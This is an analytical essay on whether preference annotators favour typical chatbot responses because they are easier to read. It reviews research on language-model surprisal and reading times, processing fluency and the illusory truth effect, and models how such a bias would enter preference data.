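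Oh and Schuler traced the problem largely to names, nouns and adjectives, which large models predict much more easily than people do. A large model may give "Osnabrück" a high probability in a sentence about where diplomats negotiated the Peace of Westphalia, because the fact appears many times in its training data. Most readers haven't come across it nearly as often, so they slow down at the name. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models matched readers best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than current base models are trained on. With further training, the models' predictions gradually moved away from human expectations.

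This problem may be less serious when comparing two versions of the same text. Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated surprisal for their original and simplified news paragraphs with 32 models of up to 13 billion parameters. The choice of model mattered a lot for predicting how easy different sentences were to read, but much less for predicting how much easier a sentence became after simplification. Two responses to one prompt share a topic and often many names, so part of the effect of a large model's unusual knowledge should cancel out when they are compared.

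Surprisal also seriously underestimates the difficulty of sentences that mislead the reader. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", people take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell", and then have to reinterpret the horse as one that someone raced past the barn. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, cite a large study in which surprisal predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown. In their own tests on three kinds of misleading sentence, the small GPT-2 predicted between 7% and 19% of the slowdown. For sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, the model predicted a delay of about 10 milliseconds on the word after "remained", where people slowed down by about 50 milliseconds.

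The fault could lie in the theory or in the model's probabilities. Readers may have to rebuild the sentence, which takes effort beyond surprisal, or "fell" may be much less probable to a person than to GPT-2. Yoshida and colleagues adjusted GPT-2 until its surprisal matched reading times on some misleading sentences, then tested it on others. The adjusted model predicted 73% to 83% of the slowdown, and it predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before. A model with suitable probabilities can therefore account for most of the effect. But Yoshida and colleagues worried that if researchers can adjust the probabilities freely, it's hard to see what result could count against surprisal theory. The title of another paper, *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), suggests that the dispute is still active.

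Premise 1 does not depend on how this dispute ends, because it is about ordinary base models, whose probabilities do not match readers' in these cases. Yoshida and colleagues' adjustment made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, raising its average surprisal on one set of stories from about 5.7 to 6.3 bits per token. A model that matches human readers better can therefore be worse at predicting text, which is what base models are trained to do.

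Predictability does not fully explain why some sentences are hard to read. People slow down more at the verb in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", although the verb is more predictable in the harder version. The usual explanation is that readers have to keep the reporter in memory until they reach "attacked". Yoshida and colleagues tried to adjust language models' probabilities to match this difference, but the best model reproduced only 22% of it. The demand on memory may also help explain why a contract can be predictable but tiring to read, since legal sentences often separate words that belong together.

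Training on human preferences does not clearly make a model better at predicting how people read. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) compared base models with seven models trained to follow instructions, some of them with human feedback. Some of these models predicted reading times better than their own base versions, and others did worse. But in 32 of 34 comparisons, they predicted reading times less well than would be expected of a base model that was equally good at predicting the text. For estimating reading ease, a base model, preferably a small one, is therefore a better source of probabilities than the chatbot that wrote the responses.

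More recent work suggests that surprisal is only one of several useful predictors of reading time. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the best predictions come from models that behave like simple counts of short word sequences. It also cites evidence that word frequency alone can explain much of the effect of surprisal. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) finds that activity in a model's early layers is better than surprisal at predicting how long people first look at a word, but surprisal is better at predicting the total time they spend on it. The best predictor also differed between languages.

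### From words to whole responses

An annotator judges a whole response, so Premise 1 needs a link between a response's average log-probability and how easy the response is to read. Gruteke Klein and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They used 162 paragraphs from news articles that language teachers had simplified, which lowered average surprisal from 5.01 to 4.77 bits per word. Native English speakers spent about 12 milliseconds less on each word they looked at in the simplified version, and non-native speakers about 32 milliseconds less. Surprisal was also useful for predicting the reading times of the 304 participants who were looking for the answer to a question they had already seen, which is closer to how annotators read.

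Predictability alone can't explain a gain of this size. Each bit of surprisal adds 2 to 4 milliseconds to the reading time for a word and up to 2 milliseconds for the next word, so a drop of 0.24 bits should save 0.5 to 1.4 milliseconds. Those rates come from people's first look at a word and may understate the total saving, but the teachers had also used shorter, more common words and shorter sentences. In these paragraphs, lower surprisal may mostly have reflected the teachers' other helpful changes.

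Premise 1 is that probable text is easier to read, which can be true even if predictability is only a sign of ease and not a cause. Readers will also find typical text easier if it tends to use short, common words. But the link between predictability and ease then depends on who wrote the text and why. Teachers who simplify an article try to make its words both shorter and more predictable. A chatbot's conventional phrasing may be more predictable but use longer words, as the conventional answer about stale bread does.

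Average surprisal can also hide the places where readers get stuck. Suppose every word in one 20-word sentence has a surprisal of 4 bits, while another sentence has 19 words at 3 bits and one at 23. Both average 4 bits, and if reading time depended only on total surprisal, both would take equally long to read. But the misleading sentences suggest that a reader may lose far more time on the one unexpected word than the usual rate per bit implies. This difficulty could spoil the impression of an otherwise smooth response.

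Padding, by contrast, lowers average surprisal without making anything easier to read. Suppose a 100-word response averages 5 bits per word, and a writer adds 20 words of stock phrases, such as "it is important to note that", that average 1 bit each. The average falls to 4.3 bits and the response looks more typical, but none of the original words is easier to read. At a quarter of a second per word, the padding also adds about five seconds of reading time.

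Formatting can have the same effect. Once a response has started a numbered list, the next number is almost certain, and so are many of the symbols that produce headings and bold type. These tokens all count toward the average, even though the annotator may see only the formatted page. The layout may well help the reader, but the probability of the symbols does not measure how much.

Averaging surprisal over tokens instead of words can understate the difficulty of rare words. Models often split a rare word into several tokens, and the later tokens are easy to predict from the first. If the three tokens of a technical term have surprisals of 10, 1 and 1 bits, the term has a surprisal of 12 bits. An average over tokens counts it as three units of 4 bits each, which makes it look no harder than ordinary prose. Reading researchers therefore add together the surprisals of a word's tokens.

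Surprisal depends on what a response says as well as how it says it. One answer about stale bread might advise keeping the loaf in a bread bin, while another might warn that bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The warning could be worded just as plainly and still have a lower probability because fewer people mention it. Gruteke Klein and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing versions of the same paragraph. In ordinary preference data, two responses often make different points, so a difference in log-probability may reflect how common the content is rather than how easy the wording is to read.

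### Reading time and the feeling of ease

The effects in Premise 2 come from how easy a text feels, or at least from ease that influences readers' judgments without their noticing it. Reading time is indirect evidence of either. People may read quickly because a text is clear, because they already know the subject, or because they are bored and skimming. Gruteke Klein and colleagues acknowledge that eye movements also reflect interest, familiarity with the topic and reading strategy.

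The time differences are also small over a whole response. Suppose one 200-word response averages one bit less per word than another, which is about four times the difference between the original and simplified news paragraphs. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, predictability alone would save the reader 0.4 to 0.8 seconds out of about 50, much less than the delay from the hard-to-read font in Meyer and colleagues' experiments. An annotator is unlikely to feel a difference of 1% or 2% directly.

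People's opinions about which text is easier may not match their eye movements either. Two of the readability tools that Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested were trained on people's comparisons of pairs of texts. One used answers to "Which text is easier to understand?" and the other used answers about which text people had read more quickly. Both tools predicted measured reading ease poorly. This is weak evidence about people's opinions, because the tools may have learned them badly and the pairs covered different topics. But Shain and colleagues also note that researchers do not yet understand well how difficulty during reading relates to people's later judgments.

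The most direct link between probability and ratings comes from a measure called SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio. It subtracts the log-probability that a sentence would have from word frequency alone:

SLOR = average log-probability in context − average log-probability from word frequency

Suppose a sentence about kidney disease averages 6 bits of surprisal, but its words are so rare that frequency alone would give 12. Its SLOR is the difference, 6 bits. A clumsy sentence of common words might also average 6 bits, but frequency alone would give 8, so its SLOR is only 2. The medical sentence has the higher SLOR because its words fit their context much better.

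Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite work in which this measure correlated well with people's ratings of sentence fluency. "Fluency" there means how natural a sentence sounds, not how easy it feels to read, and neither rating is a judgment of a response's quality. The result still suggests that a model's probabilities capture something readers notice. It also suggests that correcting for rare words may bring log-probability closer to readers' impressions, whereas the plain average makes every technical answer look less natural.

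How much simplification eases reading also depends on the reader. In Gruteke Klein and colleagues' data, 69% of non-native readers read the simplified paragraphs significantly faster, compared with 42% of native readers. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) finds that the relationship between surprisal and reading times varies with proficiency. Native speakers may understand no more even when simplification speeds up their reading. Several studies that Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite found clear differences in reading ease among native adults but almost none in comprehension scores.

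Premise 1 is well supported for single words, and plausible for responses that make the same points at a similar length and in a similar format. Average log-probability is a poor measure of how easy responses feel to read when they differ in content or layout. The two bread answers suit the measure because they have the same content and length. Suppose, using invented figures, that the conventional answer averaged 4 bits per word and the unusual one 6. The total difference over nineteen words would be 38 bits. The conventional answer's predictability alone would save the reader about a tenth of a second, and the shorter words in the unusual answer would cancel some of that. The unusual answer might still feel harder if readers had to stop and work out how a loaf could "set around" crystals, but average surprisal would not measure how much harder.

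## Relative fluency in side-by-side comparisons

The conventional bread answer might save its reader only about a tenth of a second, but annotators read one answer right after the other, and people often notice a change when they would not have noticed a constant level. Premise 3 is that ease still raises judgments when people compare two texts carefully, side by side. Some psychologists go further and argue that ease matters mainly because of comparison. They study relative fluency, which is how easy something is to process compared with what surrounds it or with what the reader expected.

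### Easier than expected

Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, give the example of lifting a barbell that looks heavy. The lifter doesn't think about the weight if the barbell is heavy, but notices immediately if it is a plastic dummy.

The first evidence came from research on memory. In 1998, the psychologists Whittlesea and Williams had people read aloud real words, such as "bottle", and non-words, such as "tlamnic", and say which ones they had already seen in the experiment. Some non-words, such as "phrawg", looked strange but sounded like real words. People processed these more slowly than real words but were more likely to wrongly report having seen them before. Whittlesea and Williams explained this by what they called discrepancy attribution: when something is easier to process than people expected, they look for a reason, and in a memory test the obvious reason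 is that they have seen it before.

Hansen and Wänke found a similar pattern with opinions. They asked people for either two or eight arguments for or against voting over the internet. People usually find a position more convincing after easily giving two arguments for it than after struggling to give eight. Here, people first did four other tasks that became steadily harder or easier, so they expected the fifth to be hard or easy. The usual effect appeared only when the task did not match that expectation. People's expectations did not affect how easy they said the task had been, so Wänke and Hansen think surprise changes how much people rely on ease rather than how strongly they feel it.

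If this is right, an unusual answer could sometimes benefit from being easy to understand. An annotator may expect a strangely worded explanation to be hard, understand it immediately, and judge it more favorably than a conventional answer that was as easy as expected.

Winkielman and colleagues agree that expectations matter, but argue that ease is also pleasant in itself. Two push-ups feel easy and twenty feel hard, whatever a person expected. They add that surprising ease can be disappointing, as when a puzzle turns out to be too simple. Wänke and Hansen allow that the absolute level of ease may matter, but point out that most experiments cannot separate it from ease relative to expectations. A hard-to-read font, for example, is both difficult and more difficult than readers expect.

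### Mixed and unmixed lists

In *Mix me a list*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009) gave some people the usual mixture of repeated and new items to rate, and others only repeated items. Repetition strongly increased both liking and perceived truth in the mixed list, but both effects disappeared when all the items were repeated. The repeated items were presumably easier to process in both lists, but people with the unmixed list had nothing harder to compare them with.

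Some experiments that varied print contrast instead of repetition have given similar results. In a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, people judged a statement in high-contrast print truer than one in low-contrast print only if the contrast differed from that of the statements just before it. Laham, Alter and Goodwin found that people judged moral violations, such as a family eating its dead dog, less harshly when clear print followed faint print, but not when the print stayed the same. However, in more recent experiments, Aktepe and Heck found no effect of contrast on perceived truth, even when the contrast changed unexpectedly. The evidence from repetition is therefore more important here.

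An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues seems to support the relative account. Ye and colleagues report that it found a larger difference between old and new statements in the final test (d = 0.53) than between the first and second ratings of the same statements (d = 0.39). Wänke and Hansen infer that repeated statements gained credibility while new ones lost some by comparison. But the rise between readings may also have been smaller because researchers must ask for a truth rating at the first reading to measure it. Ye and colleagues found that this greatly weakens the effect of repetition (g = 0.10, compared with 0.42 after an unrelated task).

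Ye and colleagues also compared the two kinds of design directly. The average g was 0.38 when the same people judged old and new statements, based on 361 effect sizes, and 0.17 when one group judged only old statements and another only new ones. The second average comes from just five effect sizes, and its 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.61, so the true effect without comparison could be zero, or larger than the effect with it. The difference between the designs is in the direction the relative account predicts, but it was not statistically reliable, and there are too few effect sizes of the second kind to conclude that the designs are equivalent.

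Comparisons between groups can miss an effect of ease. If one group sees only clear pictures and another sees only unclear ones, each may use the middle of the scale for an average picture of the kind it sees. The groups' ratings could then be equal even if ease made the clear pictures more pleasant.

Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015) provide a partial check in *Everything's Relative*. They flashed simple drawings of objects such as anchors and spoons for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Some drawings were clear and others were covered in visual noise. People rated how easy each drawing was to perceive and how much they liked it on seven-point scales. The table shows their ratings averaged over the four display times.

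| Design | Drawings | Felt ease | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one kind (64 people) | Clear | 6.17 | 3.77 |
| | Noisy | 5.32 | 3.92 |
| Each person saw both kinds (33 people) | Clear | 6.72 | 4.26 |
| | Noisy | 5.20 | 3.23 |

Clear drawings felt easier than noisy ones whether people saw both kinds or only one, but people liked the clear drawings more only when they saw both. Groups that saw only one kind still differed in their ratings of ease, which shows that people did not completely adjust their use of that scale to the drawings they saw. They may have done so for liking, since there is no obvious standard for how much to like a drawing of a spoon.

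The gap in felt ease was also larger when people saw both kinds, at about 1.5 points compared with 0.9. This conflicts with Wänke and Hansen's view that context mainly changes how people use the feeling, and suggests that direct comparison can also make the feeling stronger.

A simple formula shows what the relative account could mean for a pair of responses:

judgment = quality + b × (ease − standard)

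Here b is how strongly ease affects the judgment. If everything a person reads is equally easy, ease equals the standard and has no effect, as in the unmixed lists. Suppose two equally good responses differ in ease by D. If the annotator judges both against the same standard, such as the average chatbot response, the easier one is rated b × D higher. If they judge each response against the other, the easier one gains b × D and the harder one loses the same amount, so the gap is 2 × b × D. Nobody has shown that annotators do either, but on this account ease should matter in side-by-side comparisons.

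Participants in these experiments saw items one at a time, whereas annotators can reread the responses they compare. The items were pictures and single statements, which give people far less to judge than two full responses do.

### Standing out from the rest

Comparison could produce the same results even if ease played no part. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argue that people like frequent items more because those items stand out from the others. They noticed that in earlier experiments, people's liking for Chinese characters shown nine times depended on how often other characters had appeared. On a scale from −3 to 3, liking averaged 0.77 when the others had appeared three times, but −0.02 when they had appeared 243 times. These averages come from different experiments, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran new experiments to test the idea.

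The main test used Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. Some of the 400 participants saw a slideshow in which some items appeared once, some three times and some nine times. Their liking rose from −0.04 for items shown once to 0.48 for items shown nine times. Other participants saw slideshows in which every item appeared equally often. Liking was 0.36 among those who saw each item once and 0.58 among those who saw each item nine times. This smaller difference was still statistically significant, so repetition may have some effect without a contrast between frequent and rare items. However, these participants also rated items they had never seen, which gave them something to compare with.

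The two designs differed most for items shown once, which people liked much less when other items had appeared more often. Comparison therefore seems to have hurt the rare items more than it helped the frequent ones. If the same is true of prose, the bias would come mostly from unusual responses seeming worse next to conventional ones.

In another experiment, with 192 people, items shown nine times were either the most frequent in the slideshow or the least. People liked the relatively frequent items more, and the number of showings made no detectable further difference. The benefit appeared for words with positive meanings but not negative ones. But an experiment with 105 people found no significant effect of repetition on liking. Those participants also had to press a key whenever a particular item appeared, and they liked that item much more than the others (0.69 compared with 0.04). The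 extra task may have distracted them from the repetition.

Mrkva and Van Boven also asked people to rate how much each item stood out and how easy it was to process. In their statistical models, standing out accounted for more of repetition's effect on liking than ease did in most of the experiments. The models rely on these ratings and can't establish cause. Mrkva and Van Boven acknowledge that their results do not rule out fluency, because people judge ease by comparison too.

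Their last experiment separated the effect of standing out from the effect of being easy to read more directly. They showed 180 people sets of nine words or characters in which one was a different shade of grey. By changing the background, they made the odd one out either easier or harder to read than the rest. Standing out raised liking by 0.38 points, and being easy to read raised it by 0.39. People liked a hard-to-read odd one out about as much as an easy-to-read item that blended in (0.26 and 0.27).

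These two effects could work against each other in annotation. An annotator who has read conventional responses all morning may find the conventional bread answer easier to read, but the unusual one will stand out more. The preference for conventional text would then be weaker than ease alone would produce, and annotators might even prefer the unusual answer. But Mrkva and Van Boven measured liking for simple items, so it is unclear whether standing out makes a text seem more accurate or better written.

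### When comparison weakens the effect of ease

Comparing two responses also makes differences in their content easier to see. Suppose a recipe leaves out the oven temperature. A reader who sees only that recipe may not notice, but the gap is obvious next to a recipe that includes the temperature. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) describe people using ease to judge an "otherwise unknown or uncertain property". An annotator who has noticed the missing temperature has less need to rely on ease.

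Comparing the content of two responses protects least against the influence of reading ease when the responses are nearly equal. If an annotator finds the same ingredients, steps and temperature in two recipes, none of these can outweigh reading ease. The annotator still has to choose, and may pick the recipe that reads more smoothly.

Seeing two answers side by side might also help annotators discount how easy an answer is to read. An annotator may notice that one answer uses familiar stock phrases and realise that this is why it was easier to read.

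Forster and colleagues found no sign of this discounting. People who saw both kinds of drawing almost certainly noticed the visual noise, yet they still preferred the clear drawings by about a point. The preference was also not detectably weaker among those who rated ease first, which gave them a reason to think about it. But with 33 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of rating order. People may also just dislike noisy pictures, in which case they had nothing to discount.

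The best test would make people choose between an easier option and a better one, but there is little evidence of this kind. Kirby's students chose between letters, and Shulman and colleagues' participants chose among headlines, but neither experiment set ease against quality. *Make It Short and Easy* comes closer, reporting that people with simpler usernames seem more trustworthy, beyond the effect of their objective reputation. This suggests that ease can still matter when people have relevant information. However, a username is much shorter than a response, and judging someone's trustworthiness differs from choosing between two texts.

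Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) show in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* that even a photo that provides no evidence for a claim can affect whether people accept it when they see some claims with photos and others without. People more often accepted the claim that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches when it appeared with a photo of macadamia nuts. But they made these judgments rapidly, without the checking and written reasons that Wang and colleagues required of annotators.

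### From an effect on ratings to a choice

If ease does affect a comparison, we can calculate how often it would change the choice. Suppose an annotator forms an impression of each response, and that these impressions are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √2. If the easier response has an advantage of e from ease, and the harder one is better by q, then:

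P(easier response chosen) = Φ((e − q) / √2)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The average effect of repetition on perceived truth is 0.37. For two equally good responses and an advantage of that size, the result is Φ(0.37/√2) = Φ(0.26), or about 60%. The table shows what happens when the harder response is better.

| Quality advantage of the harder response (q) | Easier response chosen if e = 0.37 | Easier response chosen if ease has no effect |
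|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 44% |
| 0.37 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 36% |
| 1 | 33% | 24% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% |

A quality difference of 0.37 cancels the advantage, and at 0.5 the better response wins most of the time. By convention, these differences are small to medium, so ease would determine which response usually wins only when the two are fairly close in quality.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for annotators. The figure of 0.37 comes from studies that repeated claims, mostly trivia, rather than studies of conventional wording. In nearly all of the experiments behind it, people saw old and new claims together, so comparison may already have increased the effect. The estimate from experiments that showed old and new claims to separate groups is 0.17, which is uncertain and would mean that people choose the easier of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time.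 Averaging over statements may also have inflated the 0.37, as it did Hassan and Barber's result.

The calculation also assumes that an annotator's impressions of the two responses are independent, which affects the result. A strict annotator may rate both responses lower, and this shared strictness cancels out in the comparison. If the impressions have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 1 instead of √2, and annotators choose a response with an advantage of 0.37 over an otherwise equal one 64% of the time.

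Even when the better response wins most comparisons, the bias remains in the data. In the table, a response that is better by 0.5 should win 64% of the time but wins only 54%. Under the standard reward-model formula, a 54% win rate implies a score gap of about 0.15, while 64% would imply 0.57. The reward model would still rank the two responses correctly, but it would learn only about a quarter of the difference in quality.

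## Time pressure, mental load and careful judgment

According to Premise 3, ease of reading raises people's judgments of a text even when they compare texts carefully. Many people would expect care to remove the effect, because hurried or distracted readers might go by how smoothly a text reads, while readers with time to think would look at what it says.

Psychologists often explain this expectation by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. Fast, effortless thinking relies on simple cues such as ease, while people use slow, effortful thinking only when they have both the motivation and the mental capacity. If ease acts through fast thinking, then hurry, distraction or indifference should each strengthen its influence. Researchers can test this well with the illusory truth effect, because they can change the conditions both when people first read a claim and when they later judge it.

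### Time, warnings and money

The table shows the average size of the effect under different conditions in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues.

| Condition | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At first reading** | | | |
| People judged truth | 78 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| People did an unrelated task | 213 | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| People just read or listened | 73 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
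| Warning that some claims might be false | 163 | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| No warning | 41 | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| **At the later judgment** | | | |
| Up to 5 seconds per claim | 29 | 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| As long as people liked | 314 | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| A fixed time above 5 seconds | 19 | 0.27 | −0.02 to 0.56 |
| Warning that some claims might be false | 66 | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.48 |
| No warning | 41 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.49 |

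Neither the time allowed nor a warning at the later judgment reliably changed the size of the effect. The effect was smallest when people had a fixed time of more than five seconds, but the intervals overlap widely. The warnings were general because Ye and colleagues excluded studies of methods designed to reduce the effect. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, cite work in which warning people about the effect itself reduced it but did not remove it.

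Five seconds is enough time to read a short statement and think about it, but Ye and colleagues also cite research that put people under much more time pressure. In three experiments at the University of Mannheim, a total of 317 students judged whether repeated and new trivia statements were true. Some had to answer within about a second of reading or hearing each statement, while others had no time limit. In the third experiment, the researchers reworded the repeated claims, stressed accuracy and promised everyone feedback. Across the three experiments, the repetition effect (g) was 0.45 under time pressure and 0.54 without it. The results were 16 times as probable if time pressure had no influence on the effect as if it made the effect larger.

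One possible reason is that time pressure also shrinks differences in how easily people process statements. In the first experiment, students answered repeated statements faster than new ones by about 600 milliseconds without a time limit, but by only 45 milliseconds under pressure. Another explanation comes from the referential account. If repetition and knowledge act through the same links in memory, people can use what they know almost as quickly as they notice that a claim is familiar. Students under pressure were indeed no worse at telling true statements from false ones.

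Time pressure did more harm with news. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that people in a hurry were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. They also relied slightly less on how familiar a headline seemed, so greater reliance on familiarity does not explain their mistakes. An annotator in a hurry might similarly miss an error without being more biased towards familiar claims.

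Paying people for accuracy does not seem to make them less likely to believe repeated statements either. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, offered a reward for each truth judgment in a large preregistered experiment. People offered the reward took longer to answer, but they called about as many statements true as people without it, and got about as many right. Extra time also did not help people who read maths problems in a hard-to-read font.

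Careful people may not correct for repetition because, as Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note, people tend to underestimate its influence on their own judgments of truth.

### Two kinds of distraction

The best evidence that care helps comes from Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*. They had 113 students listen to trivia statements and then rate a mixture of old and new ones on a seven-point scale. Before rating the statements, all the students memorised a string of eight characters. Half wrote it down immediately, and the others remembered it until they had finished. The researchers also asked some students for first impressions and others for careful judgments.

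Repetition raised ratings by 1.03 points among careful students who had nothing to remember, and by an average of about 1.6 points in the other three groups. This fits the idea that people need both motivation and mental capacity to reduce the effect. But the effect was still large in the first group, which called 71% of the repeated statements true and 46% of the new ones. In an unpublished study, Nadarevic and Rinnewitz also asked for either intuitive or careful judgments and found no difference in the effect.

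Garcia-Marques and colleagues then tested 62 students with new statements in strong or weak colour contrast. Careful students with nothing to remember rated the easier-to-read statements as less true, while the other groups rated them as slightly truer. The researchers suggest that these careful students noticed the contrast and overcorrected for it. They also suggest that people distrust ease that comes from print but accept ease that comes from meaning as a reasonable sign of truth. If so, judging carefully would do little to stop differences in conceptual fluency from affecting annotators. However, each group had only about 15 students, and Aktepe and Heck found no effect of contrast on truth ratings.

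A different distraction reduced the effect of repetition. In Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, some people had to say whether an underlined word in each claim had fewer than three vowels. The researchers had predicted that this task would increase the effect. The task made no reliable difference in the first experiment, with 132 people, but reduced the effect in the next two. The table shows how much repetition raised truth ratings on a six-point scale.

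| When people counted vowels | 181 online workers | 162 university participants |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| At first reading | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| At the later judgment | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Both times | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Counting vowels draws attention away from what a claim means, so people may have remembered less of the claims. People who counted more accurately showed a larger effect of repetition, with an average correlation of 0.25 across four experiments. Perhaps they were better at doing two things at once and still took in the meaning.

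This could also explain why the two distractions had different effects. Someone remembering a string of characters can still follow a claim but has less capacity to question it, while someone counting vowels may not follow it properly. The two sets of experiments differed in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### Checking claims at first reading

What people do when they first read a claim matters much more. With a g of 0.42, a randomly chosen old claim gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen new one about 62% of the time. If people judged the truth of the old claims when they first read them, g is 0.10 and the figure is only 53%.

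Paying attention to a claim does not by itself prevent repetition from making it seem truer. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Hawkins and Hoch in which people first rated advertising statements either for truth or for how easy they were to understand. Those who had rated ease later showed a stronger effect of repetition. In another experiment, Brashier and colleagues found that checking facts at first reading reduced the effect, at least when people knew enough to check them. An annotator who reads a response only for clarity may therefore be more susceptible to the effect than one who reads it for accuracy.

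Ye and colleagues suggest that judging whether a claim is true brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people later rely less on ease of processing. Alternatively, people may store a claim as if it were true when they just read it, but remember it as false if they judged it false.

Judging whether statements are true when first reading them protects against the effect of repetition only briefly. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no effect of repetition ten minutes after people had first judged the statements. Ye and colleagues report that the protection disappears after about two days, and that forgetting the statements does not fully explain this.

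Early checking also seems to help professional content moderators, whose work is similar to annotation. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* that reminding moderators to think about accuracy protected them from the effect. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite the same research as evidence that professional experience does not make people immune to it.

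Clear signs that a claim is false have an even stronger effect. When these accompanied the first reading, people later rated the repeated claims as slightly less true than new ones (g = −0.18). Feedback, an unreliable source or wording such as "it is unlikely that" seemed to work better than a label, although there were few results for each. Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from general warnings on average, but they cite an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues in which a warning reduced the effect of repetition only if it came before the first reading.

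Annotators usually judge accuracy as they read. For a day or two, this should make them less likely to believe a false claim just because an earlier response contained it. But they have also seen many claims in ordinary reading without checking them, and these may still seem truer than new ones.

### Are some people less susceptible?

If some people are consistently less affected by repetition, a company could try to hire them as annotators. To find them, it would need a test that measures each person's susceptibility accurately. Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed 32 studies to see how well existing experiments do this. They calculated γ, the spread of true effects between people divided by the random spread of one person's ratings. If each person rates L old statements and L new ones, the reliability of their measured effect is:

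reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Reliability runs from 0, where the measured differences between people are entirely due to chance, to 1, where they are entirely real. The median γ was 0.41. With 20 statements of each kind, this gives a reliability of 0.63, which is too low to judge individual applicants with much confidence.

People also differ less in conditions that weaken the average effect. In one experiment, γ was 0.61 among people who had first sorted statements by topic, but only 0.04 among people who had first judged their truth. In data from Henderson, Simons and Barr, it fell from 0.54 in the immediate test to 0.08 after a week. With 20 statements of each kind, a γ of 0.08 gives a reliability of 0.06. Earlier research suggests that repetition makes claims seem truer to some people and has no effect on others, but doesn't truly make them seem less true to anyone. If so, when the average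 effect is close to zero, nearly everyone's effect must be too.

It is also unclear whether someone who resists the effect on one day will resist it on another. Calio and colleagues tested the same people a week apart and found almost no correlation between the two sets of results. People's susceptibility may change, or the experiment may have measured it badly because it used only 20 old and 20 new statements.

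Poor measurement may also explain why studies of thinking style disagree. In large samples, De Keersmaecker and colleagues found that neither cognitive ability nor a preference for deliberation over intuition changed the effect of repetition. But *Is it all about the feeling?* reports that after ten minutes, repetition had less effect on people who preferred to deliberate and more on people with a strong need for definite answers.

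Enjoying hard thinking may even make people more susceptible. Newman, Jalbert and colleagues found this in one experiment but not in the next. One possible explanation is that people who enjoy thinking spend more effort on what a claim means without asking whether it is true. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom, repetition had a larger effect when people had first described how each statement related to them than when they had only noted its position on the screen. Thinking hard about a response therefore may not protect an annotator who doesn't also check it.

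### Judgments other than truth

Careful thought may affect other judgments differently. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people positive stereotypes such as "Italians are family-oriented". They then explained why judging individuals by stereotypes is harmful, and asked 90 of the participants how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group. On a 0-100 scale, participants rated this slightly less wrong for stereotypes they had just seen (42.1) than for new ones (44.2). The explanation did not prevent the effect, but the experiment can't show whether it reduced the effect, because everyone who made these moral ratings received the explanation.

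Checking facts at first reading may also help less with judgments of style, because an annotator can look up whether the capybara is a marsupial but not whether a sentence is elegant. They could still ask themselves whether they prefer a phrase only because they have seen it often, but they would first have to notice that it is familiar.

Time pressure may affect judgments of a writer's intelligence more than judgments of truth. Unpublished work that Oppenheimer mentions suggests that people discount difficulty less readily when they are short of time. If so, hurried annotators could be more biased when they judge how competent a response seems, even if time pressure does not make familiar claims seem truer to them.

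## Whether preference data show a taste for typical text

According to Premise 4, annotators prefer typical text because it is easy to read, not because it is better. Psychology experiments can show how ease of reading affects judgments in general, but the premise is about what annotators choose. The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who looked for such a preference in existing preference data.

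### Typicality and helpfulness in HelpSteer

They describe the reward that annotators give to a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well the response does its task, π(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives the response, and ε is noise. If α is positive, annotators favour the more typical of two responses that do the task equally well.

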